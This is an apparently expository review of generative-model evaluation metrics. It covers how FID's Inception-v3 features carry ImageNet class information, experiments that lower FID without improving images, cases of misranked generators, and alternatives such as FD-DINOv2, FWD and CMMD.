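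A very wide RBF kernel puts little weight on the higher moments, which could make the test less thorough than it sounds. The researchers tried seven widths, varying the kernel's scale parameter by a factor of 64, and found similar behaviour each time. Replacing the formula therefore doesn't help as long as the features still come from Inception-v3.

### Whether the pictures improved

This evidence is relevant to the perceptual null space only if the chosen images look no better than random ones. Matching classes could improve image quality by accident. For instance, if the classifier tends to assign StyleGAN2's worst failures to classes that are rare among real images, matching the real class counts would discard many of them, and the lower FID would reflect a real improvement.

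Kynkäänniemi and colleagues published uncurated grids of images from before and after the selection, and saw no clear improvement. They also compared the 10% of candidates with the largest weights to the 10% with the smallest. Both groups contained realistic faces and obviously flawed ones, in roughly the same proportions. If the optimisation had worked mainly by removing bad images, the flawed faces should have been concentrated in the low-weight group.

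These were the researchers' own impressions, and they ran no formal study in which other people rated the resampled sets blind. That matters more if the effect is small. If a fifth of the portraits had visible flaws, then by the usual statistical standards, raters would need about 6,000 pictures from each set to detect a 10% drop in that share, but only about 100 to detect a drop of two thirds. So looking at the grids is reasonable evidence against an improvement near 66%, but it can't rule out a small one.

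The FD-CLIP results are also consistent with some improvement in the images. FD-CLIP fell by 4.3% on faces, 10.7% on cats and 11.1% on places. An early version of the paper stated that one could manipulate FID "without actually improving the generated results". The later version has "without meaningfully improving the generated results", which fits the numbers better.

A 4% fall in FD-CLIP could still represent a considerable improvement if FD-CLIP hardly responds to anything. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues address this by comparing two face generators with almost the same FID, StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN. StyleGAN2's faces have visibly fewer distortions, and its FD-CLIP is about 40% lower (2.76 against 4.67), so FD-CLIP can change a lot when images differ visibly. The selection lowered FD-CLIP on faces by only 0.12 points, about 6% of the gap between the two generators.

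This answer holds for faces, though a single pair of generators can't show how FD-CLIP responds to slight improvements. There is no such comparison for cats and places, and I wouldn't rule out that about a tenth of their apparent gain was real. Some of it could also come from a better mix of subjects, since CLIP also responds to what a picture shows.

The more basic objection is that the optimisation targeted FID directly, and almost any score can be improved that way. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of adversarial attack, though a much weaker one than altering the images or the generator. They used it to explore the null space and don't recommend it as a way of improving generators. The 66% is therefore what a deliberate search can achieve, not an estimate of how much FID overstates the quality of an ordinary generator.

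They also always chose the images with Inception-v3. A fairer comparison would choose them to minimise FD-CLIP and check whether that score falls just as easily. The histogram experiment avoids this objection because it chooses images using only the class counts, without using FID.

### The same test on video

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, ran a similar test on generated video. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) uses the same formula as FID, but its features come from I3D, a network trained to name human actions in video. For several generators, the researchers made 16,384 clips, optimised a weight for each clip, and used the weights to draw 2,048 of them.

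FVD fell by 40–70%. Repeating the procedure with VideoMAE-v2, a network that first learned from unlabelled video, and optimising the weights for its features lowered the distance measured with that network by 25–60%. Direct optimisation can therefore produce a large fall even with a network that, unlike I3D, did not learn from labels alone. The same is probably true of networks other than Inception-v3, so the size of the fall in FID is less informative than the lack of a comparable fall with the other extractors.

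Ge and colleagues also found that the video clips with the smallest weights looked clearly worse than those with the largest, which was not true of StyleGAN2's faces. They attribute this to video generators being less consistent. When quality varies a lot between samples, part of the drop in the score comes from a real improvement in quality, so the experiment no longer isolates the null space. The same could happen with an image generator whose quality varies more than StyleGAN2's.

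To rule out any improvement in motion, they froze every generated clip by repeating its first frame 16 times, then ran the selection again. Across ten combinations of generator and dataset, FVD fell by 32–55%, while the distance in VideoMAE-v2 features fell by only 5–13%. The following results, measured with I3D features, are for DIGAN, a generator trained on time-lapse films of the sky.

| Clips scored | FVD |
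|---|---|
| Moving clips, chosen at random | 157.1 |
| Frozen clips, chosen at random | 230.6 |
| Frozen clips, chosen to lower FVD | 115.6 |

A set of still pictures scored better on a video metric than the same generator's moving clips. This is a stricter control than looking at grids, because nobody has to judge whether the motion improved. But it covers only motion. The selected clips may have had better-looking frames, so the fall from 230.6 to 115.6 may not be entirely due to the null space.

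Ge and colleagues conclude from separate comparisons of networks that training without labels makes features more sensitive to motion. The frozen-clip test alone can't establish this, because the VideoMAE-v2 network used in it was further trained on labelled clips from a dataset whose classes differ mainly in motion. The selection may have had less effect on the score from this network because training on those labels made its features more sensitive to motion.

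### Gains that pass the check

Even if FID has a large null space, a fall in FID may have another cause. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) presents a compression method called MS-ILLM, which had lower FIDs than earlier methods. It was trained partly with VGG, an ImageNet classifier, so its developers worried that it had merely learned to reproduce ImageNet classes. They recomputed the distances on two collections of photographs with SwAV features, and MS-ILLM still had lower distances than the earlier methods.

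Compression is a favourable case, because each decompressed picture shows the same scene as its original and the class mix can change little. Checking only whether the new method still scores better in other features is less informative than it looks. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' selection lowered the SwAV distance too, by up to 16.7%, while FID fell by 72.3%. The size of the gain that remains in the other features therefore distinguishes a real improvement from a shift in classes.

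## Whether the class effect has misranked generators

The selection experiments changed the score of a single generator. The class effect matters in practice only if it has led FID to rank two real generators in the wrong order. Showing this requires evidence of which generator makes better pictures, and evidence that ImageNet classes, rather than something else, caused the misranking. Most published cases offer more evidence of the first kind than of the second.

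### Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2

The best-documented case is Projected FastGAN, which trains a small generator, FastGAN, with a faster method. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer, Chitta and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, in which the discriminator receives features from a pretrained ImageNet classifier instead of raw images. On photographs of churches, Projected FastGAN beat StyleGAN2's best FID after 1.1 million training images, while StyleGAN2 had needed 88 million.

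On faces, Projected FastGAN reached an FID of 3.08. StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 that alters its training pictures to compensate for a limited supply, reached 7.32 within a budget of 10 million pictures. Sauer and colleagues also asked 28 people to compare sheets of nine random pictures. The sheets came from these two generators, ordinary FastGAN and the real photographs. When people judged how closely the faces resembled real ones, StyleGAN2-ADA took 32% of the wins and Projected FastGAN took 5%.

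Faces were an exception. Across all ten datasets, Projected FastGAN took 25% of the wins for realism and StyleGAN2-ADA took 15%, in line with FID. The face test was also small. It had 84 comparisons, three per person, and only about 14 of them compared the two generators directly.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which StyleGAN2 had almost the same FID as the other generator but fewer distortions and a much lower FD-CLIP. The two generators also had similar recall, so a difference in variety was unlikely to explain the result. The researchers judged the distortions themselves and relied on the earlier study for human preferences.

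A later test with more answers supports the same conclusion. In *Fréchet Wavelet Distance*, Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues (2023) showed 50 volunteers pairs of one real and one generated picture and asked which looked realistic. The volunteers chose the generated picture 20% of the time for celebrity faces from Projected FastGAN and 32.5% of the time for those from DDGAN, a cross between a GAN and a diffusion model. Yet Projected FastGAN had the better FID, 6.36 against 7.64. The study collected over 1,000 answers on four generators. If the answers were spread evenly across the generators, the gap between the two percentages is about three times its standard error.

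### The proposed leak

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that information leaks from the pre-trained classifier into the generator. In Projected FastGAN, every picture passes through EfficientNet-Lite1, an ImageNet classifier whose weights stay fixed. Fixed random weights then mix the classifier's features from four depths. A small discriminator at each depth takes the mixed features as input, and the generator learns to fool all four discriminators. Sauer and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the generator does best exactly when the features of its pictures have the same distribution as those of real pictures.

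Suppose the classifier in the discriminator detects a bow tie in 4% of real portraits but in only 2% of generated ones. The discriminator can use that difference to tell them apart, so the generator learns to produce bow ties more often. Inception-v3 was trained on the same 1,000 classes, so its features for real and generated portraits also become more similar, and FID falls whether or not the faces have improved. Sauer and colleagues avoided using Inception in the discriminator to keep it from correlating with FID, but a different network trained on the same labels can still lower FID in this way.

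Veeramacheneni and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the leak. They plotted the classes that Inception-v3 predicted for real celebrity faces and for each generator's faces, and Projected FastGAN's distribution was visibly closer to the real one than DDGAN's. They also retrained Inception-v3 to recognise 40 facial attributes and recomputed the Fréchet distances.

| Faces | Generator | Ordinary FID | Distance after retraining | FD-DINOv2 |
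|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Projected FastGAN | 6.36 | 5.60 | 686 |
| CelebA-HQ | DDGAN | 7.64 | 3.15 | 200 |
| FFHQ | Projected FastGAN | 4.11 | 2.20 | 593 |
| FFHQ | StyleGAN2 | 4.28 | 0.90 | 420 |

Retraining reversed the ranking of the generators on both datasets. The network design and the formula stayed the same, so the reversal must come from what the network had learned. This does not prove that the leak was the cause. A classifier trained on ImageNet may miss a crooked mouth that one trained on faces would detect, in which case Projected FastGAN would score too well even without a leak.

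The earlier experiments give a rough idea of whether class mix alone could explain the rankings. Matching the most likely classes lowered StyleGAN2's FID on faces by 11%. The same fall would take its FFHQ score in the table from 4.28 to 3.80, below Projected FastGAN's 4.11. So class mix could account for the order on FFHQ if Projected FastGAN already matches the real classes well, though the gap there is only 4%, barely more than the variation between training seeds. On CelebA-HQ, DDGAN would need a fall of 17% to reverse the order, which is more than class matching achieved on any subject.

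Two findings by Sauer and colleagues count against the leak as the main explanation:

- On churches, they replaced an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in the discriminator with one of similar design trained on captions (CLIP). FID improved from 4.40 to 3.80, so a low FID doesn't require ImageNet features in training.
- In their comparison on faces, FD-CLIP also came out in favour of Projected FastGAN, at 7.55 against 10.3. So did the distance in SwAV features, and so did a measure of small image patches that uses no neural network.

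The second finding is a problem for anyone who treats FD-CLIP as the standard for judging other measures. People preferred StyleGAN2-ADA's faces in that comparison, so these measures, like FID, ranked the two generators wrongly. FD-CLIP put StyleGAN2 ahead only when the two generators had similar FIDs. The two studies also used different versions of CLIP, which may contribute to the difference in their results.

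Neither group matched both generators' pictures to the real class counts to see whether the ranking changes, which would settle the matter. There is good evidence that FID overrates Projected FastGAN on faces. Leaked class information is plausibly part of the reason, but how much it contributes is unknown.

Some researchers also use a classifier to choose which training pictures to keep, and others use one to tune the steps a trained generator takes to produce pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect a similar effect in both cases but measured neither. With curated training data, the effect could go the other way, because discarding unusual pictures may move the class mix further from that of the full collection.

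### DDPM and StyleSwin

The class effect might also bias FID when generators are trained without a classifier. Veeramacheneni and colleagues compared DDPM, an early diffusion model, with StyleSwin, a GAN. DDPM had the better FID on celebrity faces (19.10 against 23.26), but StyleSwin had a much better one on churches (3.19 against 9.48).

The researchers consider StyleSwin the better generator of both faces and churches. They say the predicted classes distort the ranking on faces, where DDPM's classes match those of the real images more closely than StyleSwin's do, but not on churches, where the two generators' class histograms are similar.

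This case is weaker than the one involving Projected FastGAN. No volunteers compared StyleSwin with DDPM, and the researchers compared the histograms by eye. They also call it counterintuitive that StyleSwin ranks differently on the two subjects, but a generator can be good at churches and poor at faces. StyleSwin's FID on faces would have to fall by 18% to equal DDPM's, about twice the reduction that class matching produced for StyleGAN2. Class counts alone could therefore explain the order only if StyleSwin's class mix were considerably worse than StyleGAN2's.

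### A distance without a trained network

Veeramacheneni and colleagues back their judgment with a score of their own, the Fréchet wavelet distance (FWD), which needs no training data and so can't inherit anyone's classes. It uses wavelets, simple patterns that separate coarse from fine detail:

1. A program takes each block of 2×2 pixels and replaces the four values with their sum and three differences (left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other), all divided by 2. If the top two pixels are 0.8 and the bottom two 0.2, the sum becomes 1.0, the top-bottom difference 0.6, and the others 0.
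2. Collecting each kind of value gives four grids of half the original width and height. The program treats each grid in the same way, for four rounds in all. A 256×256 picture becomes 256 grids of 16×16 values per colour, called packets.
3. For each packet $p$, the program computes the mean and covariance over the real and the generated pictures, and from these a Fréchet distance $\mathrm{FD}_p$.
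4. The score is the average over all $P = 256$ packets:

$$\mathrm{FWD} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathrm{FD}_p$$

The steps are reversible, so the packets together contain all the information in the picture. The method is also faster, processing 1,923 pictures a second, compared with 526 for FID and 53 for FD-DINOv2.

The drawback is that FWD does not measure what a picture shows. Each value in a packet is a weighted sum of pixels, so the means and covariances of the pixels determine those of the packets. Random pixels drawn with the same means and covariances as real portraits would look like smudged faces, but their FWD would still be close to 0.

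FWD can also change when the images look no different. When the researchers repeated the experiment of selecting StyleGAN2 images to lower FID, FID fell by 53% and FWD rose by 18%. They describe this as robustness, and the selection did not improve FWD. But if the selected faces look like random ones, a good measure of appearance should have stayed the same.

On celebrity faces, the alternatives to FID agree about DDPM and StyleSwin but not about much else:

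| Generator | FID | FD-DINOv2 | FWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 19.10 | 342 | 4.70 |
| StyleSwin | 23.26 | 255 | 1.53 |
| StyleGAN2 | 15.44 | 593 | 0.48 |

FWD ranks StyleGAN2 as clearly the best of the three generators, while FD-DINOv2 ranks it as clearly the worst. At least one of these metrics must be badly wrong about StyleGAN2, so without human judgments, the fact that both rank StyleSwin above DDPM is only weak evidence that StyleSwin is better.

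### Rare classes

Unbalanced training data create a different problem, because generators tend to fail on classes with very few pictures. They either repeat nearly the same picture (mode collapse) or draw a more common class instead. In *NoisyTwins*, Rangwani, Bansal and colleagues (2023) trained StyleGAN2 on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have only five or six pictures.

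The researchers compared two versions of their remedy. One only adds random noise to the code that sets which class the generator draws. The full method, NoisyTwins, also trains the generator to keep its pictures varied and true to the class. To catch failures on individual classes, they computed a Fréchet distance for each class and averaged the results.

| Score | Noise only | NoisyTwins |
|---|---|---|
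| FID, all classes together | 22.17 | 21.29 |
| FID, per class | 243.88 | 257.29 |
| FD-CLIP, all classes together | 7.11 | 6.41 |
| FD-CLIP, per class | 41.20 | 39.74 |
| Recall (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Rangwani and colleagues inspected the rare classes and found that the noise-only version had collapsed and was mixing up classes, while NoisyTwins made varied images of the correct classes. Per-class FID was the only score in the table on which the collapsed version did better. They found the same reversal in four example classes from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, and recommend computing the per-class score with CLIP features instead.

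They attribute the failure to the known weaknesses of Inception features. The mix of classes can have little effect on a score that treats each class separately, but the small number of real photographs could also explain the failure. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, and these can vary along at most 49 of the 2,048 feature directions. A generator with the full natural variety therefore appears to vary in about 2,000 directions where the real pictures do not.

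A simplified calculation shows how badly this can go. Let the features vary equally in all $d$ directions with total variance $T$, and let the real sample contain $n$ pictures. A generator with the correct mean and a share $v$ of the correct variance then gets a distance of about

$$T\left(1 + v - 2\sqrt{\frac{v\,n}{d}}\right)$$

With $n = 50$ and $d = 2{,}048$, a perfect generator ($v = 1$) scores $1.69\,T$, while one with only a quarter of the proper variance gets a better score of $1.09\,T$. The effect is smaller in practice because real features vary much more in some directions than in others. But it could still produce a reversal like the one in the table, even if ImageNet's labels had no influence.

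On CIFAR10-LT, where the most common class has 100 times as many pictures as the rarest, FID penalised class errors too little, the opposite of the null-space problem. One model drew cars when asked for trucks and aeroplanes when asked for ships, yet it had a better FID than the baseline (19.97 against 31.73). It also had a better FD-CLIP over the whole set (4.77 against 6.27), and only the per-class version gave the two models about the same score. The baseline had collapsed on the rare classes, so it is not obvious which model should have ranked higher.

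### Text-to-image generators

People ask text-to-image generators for dragons, astronauts on pigs and film posters, none of which ImageNet covers. The usual test is still to generate one picture for each of 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and compute FID against the photographs those captions describe. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports an FID of 18.74 on COCO for its larger model, but argues that the test favours generators trained on pictures that resemble COCO. The paper's own training data are mainly artistic images.

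Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, found that ranking generators by FID on COCO captions nearly reversed the order people preferred. They ran three generators at three guidance strengths each and had people rank the nine results for 100 captions. The correlation between the human and FID rankings was −0.90.

This evidence consists of only nine data points from three generators, and the raters were friends and colleagues of the researchers. But the SDXL report by Podell, English and colleagues (2023) describes a similar conflict. When users picked their favourite of four pictures, they chose one from the two versions of SDXL 85% of the time, over those from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Yet SDXL had the worst FID of the three models on COCO.

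Veeramacheneni and colleagues later extended the comparison to newer versions of Stable Diffusion, with captions from another collection:

| Version | FID | FD-DINOv2 | User rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14.9 | 125 | 14% |
| 2.1 | 15.4 | 132 | 22% |
| 3.0 Medium | 18.7 | 159 | 45% |
| 3.5 Large | 17.9 | 158 | 61% |

The version with the best FID has the lowest user rating. However, the ratings come from a public leaderboard, so users did not judge the same pictures that the researchers scored.

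The mix of classes is unlikely to have distorted the ranking here. Each generated image shares its caption with a real one, so the subjects largely match by design. FD-DINOv2, which uses a network trained without labels, also ranks the four versions in the same order as FID.

Kirstain and colleagues suspect that guidance causes FID to disagree with people's preferences. Strong guidance makes vivid pictures, which people tend to like but which look less like the amateur snapshots in COCO. Lee and Kim's analysis of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits this explanation, since the largest part of the model's distance from COCO came from scenes that were too clean and simple. FID may be measuring resemblance to COCO correctly in all these cases, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of what users want.

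### Rankings of similar generators

Defenders of FID can answer that most of these cases compare very different generators, while researchers mostly use the score to choose between versions of one design. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues themselves accept that use. *NoisyTwins* offers some support, because ordinary FID ranked its two versions correctly although they were only 4% apart. Podell and colleagues also kept using FID to compare three versions of a generator trained on ImageNet, reasoning that Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet too.

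Guidance is the clearest exception. Changing its strength leaves the network untouched, so one generator at two strengths is as close as two generators can be. Kirstain and colleagues found that real users of an early SDXL usually preferred images made at a strength of 9 to those made at 3, but also report that high strengths make FID worse. A ranking of similar generators is therefore reliable only when the change being tested does not make images more attractive to people but less like the reference photographs.

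## Whether other feature extractors remove the bias

The usual remedy for the class effect is to keep the Fréchet formula but use features from a network trained without ImageNet labels. Researchers have tried this since about 2020, first with SwAV and later with CLIP and DINOv2. On several datasets, the newer features match human judgments far better than Inception-v3's do. But they still separate the classes, and some generators are now trained using the same networks that score them.

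### How the alternatives learn

In 2021, Stanislav Morozov and colleagues proposed scoring GANs with features from SwAV, which learns from ImageNet photographs without their labels. Its training program crops and recolours each photograph in two different ways, then assigns each version to one of a few thousand groups that the network forms as it learns. The network learns to predict one version's group from the other version. According to Ali Borji's review, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), Morozov and colleagues found that features learned without labels ranked GANs more sensibly on image collections other than ImageNet, and often needed fewer pictures.

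Other groups adopted SwAV as an additional check. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021), which trains GANs using several pretrained networks, reports SwAV distances to address the concern that its method only "attacks" the usual metric. *StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark of GANs, lists SwAV scores in a separate table. But SwAV was trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3, most of which show a single object.

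CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give each picture and its own caption similar features. Captions can mention anything, including faces, so ImageNet's 1,000 categories don't limit what CLIP learns. But captions rarely describe texture or fine detail, and Stein and colleagues suspect this is why CLIP focuses on a few main objects.

DINOv2 is trained without labels or captions. One copy of the network, the student, receives part of a picture and learns to reproduce the output of a second copy, the teacher, for a different view of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also learns to predict the teacher's features for patches of the picture that are hidden from the student.

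A network with random weights can't favour ImageNet's classes, because it hasn't been trained. Muhammad Ferjad Naeem and colleagues suggested using such networks in 2020 for images unlike those in ImageNet. But random features also lack most of the perceptual information that trained features carry, as the similarity test by Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed.

DINOv2 was trained without labels, but its features still separate the ImageNet classes. Zheng and colleagues report that a simple linear classifier using these features identifies the right class for 84.5% of photographs. Inception-v3, which was trained on the labels, reaches about 78%. Because DINOv2's features separate the classes this well, their distribution must shift when the class shares change. This fits the earlier finding that FD-DINOv2 also falls when researchers spread the requested labels evenly.

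### A test with 1,036 people

Stein and colleagues compared the extractors on 41 generators, each trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the FFHQ faces or the LSUN bedrooms. They paid 1,036 people to tell real pictures from generated ones. Each person worked on a single generator, practised on 40 pictures, and then judged 200 more, half of them real, seeing the correct answer after every response. At least 25 people judged each generator, and the study collected 207,000 judgments in all. The human error rate is the share of pictures that people got wrong, so a rate of 50% would mean that people could not tell the difference.

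The researchers then computed Fréchet distances and other scores with nine extractors. Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on about 22,000 ImageNet classes, had learned from labels. The other seven were SwAV, SimCLRv2 (which also learns by comparing altered versions of ImageNet photographs), CLIP, DINOv2, two networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures (MAE and data2vec), and DreamSim, a combination of networks tuned on human judgments of similarity.

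On CIFAR-10, FID followed the human error rate closely. On the three collections of larger pictures it did not, and the bedrooms show how badly it could go wrong:

| Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% | 548 |
| ADM | diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% | 60 |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% | 636 |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 21.7% | 240 |
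| Unleashing Transformers | transformer | 3.58 | 20.9% | 440 |
| iDDPM | diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% | 166 |
| DDPM | diffusion | 5.18 | 26.7% | 230 |
| Consistency model | consistency | 8.27 | 15.5% | 429 |

ADM and Projected GAN have practically the same FID, but people confused ADM's pictures with real ones almost three times as often as they did Projected GAN's. The two generators' FD-DINOv2 scores differ by a factor of ten. FD-DINOv2 ranks the eight generators in the same order as people did, except that it swaps the consistency model and the transformer.

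Diffusion models fooled people more than any other type of generator on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the bedrooms, yet FID often ranked GANs above them. (On faces, the GANs, diffusion models and transformers did about equally well with people.) Stein and colleagues blame Inception-v3, after testing several other explanations:

- FID also rewards variety, so the diffusion models might have produced realistic but repetitive pictures. They had not. GigaGAN's variety within each ImageNet class was further from that of real photographs than most diffusion models' was, and it still had a better FID.
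- People might take unusual photographs for fakes, which would penalise varied generators. On ImageNet and faces, the rarity of a real photograph had no bearing on how often people called it fake. A weak link on bedrooms came from a few computer-rendered scenes among the "real" pictures.
- The generators with the best FD-DINOv2 might have memorised training pictures. The researchers found exact copies only on CIFAR-10.

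In the bedroom results, some of the unfairness to diffusion models probably came from two GANs' access to ImageNet features during training, on top of whatever Inception-v3 misses. Projected GAN and Diffusion-Projected GAN both learned from a discriminator that contains an ImageNet classifier, so they may benefit from the leak discussed earlier. Across all eight generators in the table, the correlation between FID and human error is −0.13, where −1 would be ideal. Without those two, it is −0.63. Six generators are too few for a firm conclusion, and StyleGAN still has a better FID than two diffusion models that fooled more people.

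The same may be true on ImageNet. StyleGAN-XL, which extends the Projected GAN method, had an FID of 2.91 and the lowest human error of all eleven generators, 15.3%. LDM, a diffusion model, had an FID of 4.29 and a human error of 30.9%.

#### Why DINOv2

SwAV's scores matched human judgments relatively poorly. Those from CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE matched much better, as did DreamSim's except on ImageNet. To choose among them, Stein and colleagues also made heatmaps with the method Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used for FID. ConvNeXt was trained on 22 times as many classes as Inception-v3, but its heatmaps showed the same narrow focus on single objects. MAE's covered textures and shapes throughout the image, with less weight on the main object. DINOv2's usually covered the whole scene while highlighting the important objects. Stein and colleagues considered this the best balance, so their recommendation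 of DINOv2 rests partly on their own idea of what a good heatmap looks like.

Scores from small versions of CLIP matched human judgments much less closely than scores from large ones, so a poor result for one version doesn't show that all versions perform poorly. The distance computed with DINOv2 was as stable with 20,000 images as FID was with 50,000.

The case for DINOv2 has some weak points. Stein and colleagues chose the weights of their candidate networks by how well they classify ImageNet photographs, so they did not select for indifference to classes. The human error rate also measures only realism, and a score can agree with it by neglecting variety. People mistook pictures from DiT, a diffusion model run with unusually strong guidance, for real photographs most often (33.0%), but the pictures were repetitive. DiT scored 5.6 on a measure of how many distinct pictures a class contains,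 against 15.9 for real photographs. Its poor FID of 17.24 was therefore arguably deserved, yet its FD-DINOv2 of 99 was the second best of eleven. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that FD-DINOv2 gives realism more weight than variety.

On faces, FD-DINOv2 was nearly the same for two models that people and FID both ranked far apart. StyleGAN2-ADA and Efficient-VDVAE, an autoencoder, both scored about 514, although people misjudged 21.5% of pictures when tested on StyleGAN2-ADA and only 8.8% when tested on Efficient-VDVAE. FID was 5.30 for StyleGAN2-ADA and 34.88 for Efficient-VDVAE.

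### Changing the extractor or the distance

In 2024, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both parts of the score at once. Their measure, CMMD, applies a kernel distance to CLIP features:

$$\mathrm{CMMD} = 1000\,\big(\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]\big), \qquad k(x,y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real pictures, $y$ and $y'$ are those of two generated ones, and σ is 10. The kernel $k$ is 1 for identical features and falls as the distance between them grows, so CMMD is 0 when pictures are as similar across the two sets as within them.

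"Rethinking FID" argues against the Gaussian fit behind FID because neither Inception-v3's features nor CLIP's are close to Gaussian. In its two-dimensional example, four clusters of points move apart while the overall mean and covariance stay fixed. The Fréchet distance stayed at 0, while the kernel distance grew. The kernel distance is also faster to compute (0.07 seconds against 7 for 30,000 images) and has no upward bias in small samples.

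The human test used Muse, a text-to-image generator that refines each picture in rounds. It compared Muse's full procedure with a shortened one that produced visibly worse pictures. Three raters looked at each pair of pictures for 1,633 prompts, and the full version won 92.5% of the comparisons, against 6.9% for the shortened one. FID, where lower is better, ranked the shortened version (18.42) ahead of the full one (21.40), and KID also ranked them in the wrong order. CMMD ranked them correctly, with 0.721 for the full version and 0.951 for the shortened one. However, the metrics were computed on pictures generated from COCO captions, which weren't the pictures the raters saw.

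In a second test, which needed no raters, the researchers converted Muse's pictures into grids of codes, replaced a fifth of the codes at random, and converted the grids back into pictures. The damage was obvious, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. Heusel and colleagues had found that FID rises with noise and blur, but that finding doesn't extend to this more complicated damage.

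KID already uses a kernel, so its failure suggests that the features matter more than the formula. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison. It correlates many scores with the human error rates from Stein and colleagues, and correlations near −1 are best.

| Features | Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Faces |
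|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Fréchet | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| Inception-v3 | polynomial kernel | −0.95 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| DINOv2 | Fréchet | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| DINOv2 | polynomial kernel | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.92 | −0.47 |
| DINOv2 | RBF kernel | −0.93 | −0.46 | −0.95 | −0.79 |
| CLIP | RBF kernel (CMMD) | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |

Replacing the Fréchet formula with the polynomial kernel changes each correlation by at most 0.13. Using DINOv2 instead of Inception-v3 changes the correlation from 0.37 to −0.76 on ImageNet and from −0.15 to −0.93 on bedrooms. On faces, switching to DINOv2 doesn't help unless the distance changes too.

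The RBF kernel makes more difference, but it helps DINOv2 on faces and hurts it on ImageNet. Chance may explain both results, because there are so few generators. With only nine face generators, a correlation of −0.50 has a 95% interval from about −0.87 to +0.25.

CMMD's kernel also does less than the two-dimensional example suggests. The released code scales each picture's CLIP features to length 1, so two pictures are never more than 2 apart, and with σ = 10 the kernel always lies between 0.98 and 1. Over such a narrow range it is almost a straight line in the squared distance, and the formula reduces to

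$$\mathrm{CMMD} \approx \frac{1000\,\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2}{\sigma^2} = 10\,\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2$$

CMMD therefore comes close to comparing only the average features of the two image sets, and it would barely detect clusters that move apart while the mean and covariance stay fixed. Its good results must come mostly from CLIP's features.

The Monge Inception Distance, proposed in 2026, replaces the Fréchet distance but keeps Inception-v3's features, which, judging by the table, are the larger problem.

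### What the new networks learned from

DINOv2 is only partly independent of ImageNet. Stein and colleagues describe its 142 million training pictures as a combination of existing research collections and pictures from the internet. Maxime Oquab and colleagues, who built DINOv2, report in their 2023 paper that about 14 million are ImageNet-22k itself, the larger collection from which the 1,000 classes come, and about 98 million are web pictures that a program retrieved because they resembled ImageNet photographs. Together these make up nearly four fifths of the total. Training ignored the labels, but ImageNet largely determined what the pictures show. However, ImageNet-22k covers far more subjects than the 1,000 classes do, including people.

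The coverage is also uneven across the world. Oquab and colleagues tested DINOv2 on household photographs from many countries and found it less accurate for homes in Africa than in Europe, and for poor households than for rich ones. CLIP probably has a similar gap, because it learned from English captions. The household test measured how well the network names objects, not how much such gaps would change a generator's FD-DINOv2. But a generator of African street scenes might have a milder version of the problem that face generators have with Inception-v3.

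Networks of this kind may also discard fine detail. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, argue that features from DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, lack information about colour and texture. In their tests of pixel accuracy (PSNR, where higher is better), SVG, a program that rebuilds pictures mainly from such features, scored 21.9 decibels, compared with 25.7 for a conventional autoencoder.

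Zheng and colleagues judged DINOv2 more favourably. Pictures rebuilt from its features had an FID of 0.49, against 0.62 for the same conventional autoencoder. Both results can be right, because FID compares whole sets of pictures, while PSNR compares each picture with its original. The rebuilt pictures may look plausible as a group even if colours and textures have shifted in individual pictures.

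FD-DINOv2 uses less information about each picture than either program. Zheng and colleagues' version keeps 256 lists of features per picture, one for each patch, whereas FD-DINOv2 uses a single list for the whole picture. Ristori and colleagues also warn that training usually teaches a network to ignore small irregularities that don't affect what a picture shows, and a generator's mistakes are often of that kind.

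### Generators built on DINOv2

Many diffusion models now learn from DINOv2, much as Projected GAN learned from an ImageNet classifier, and this could cause the same kind of leak. REPA, for example, adds a loss term that pulls the generator's middle-layer features towards those that a pretrained network, typically DINOv2, computes for the same image.

RAE, the method of Zheng and colleagues, goes further:

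1. A frozen DINOv2 turns each training picture into 256 lists of 768 features.
2. The generator learns to turn random noise into lists of that kind, without handling any pixels.
3. A separate decoder turns the finished features into a picture.

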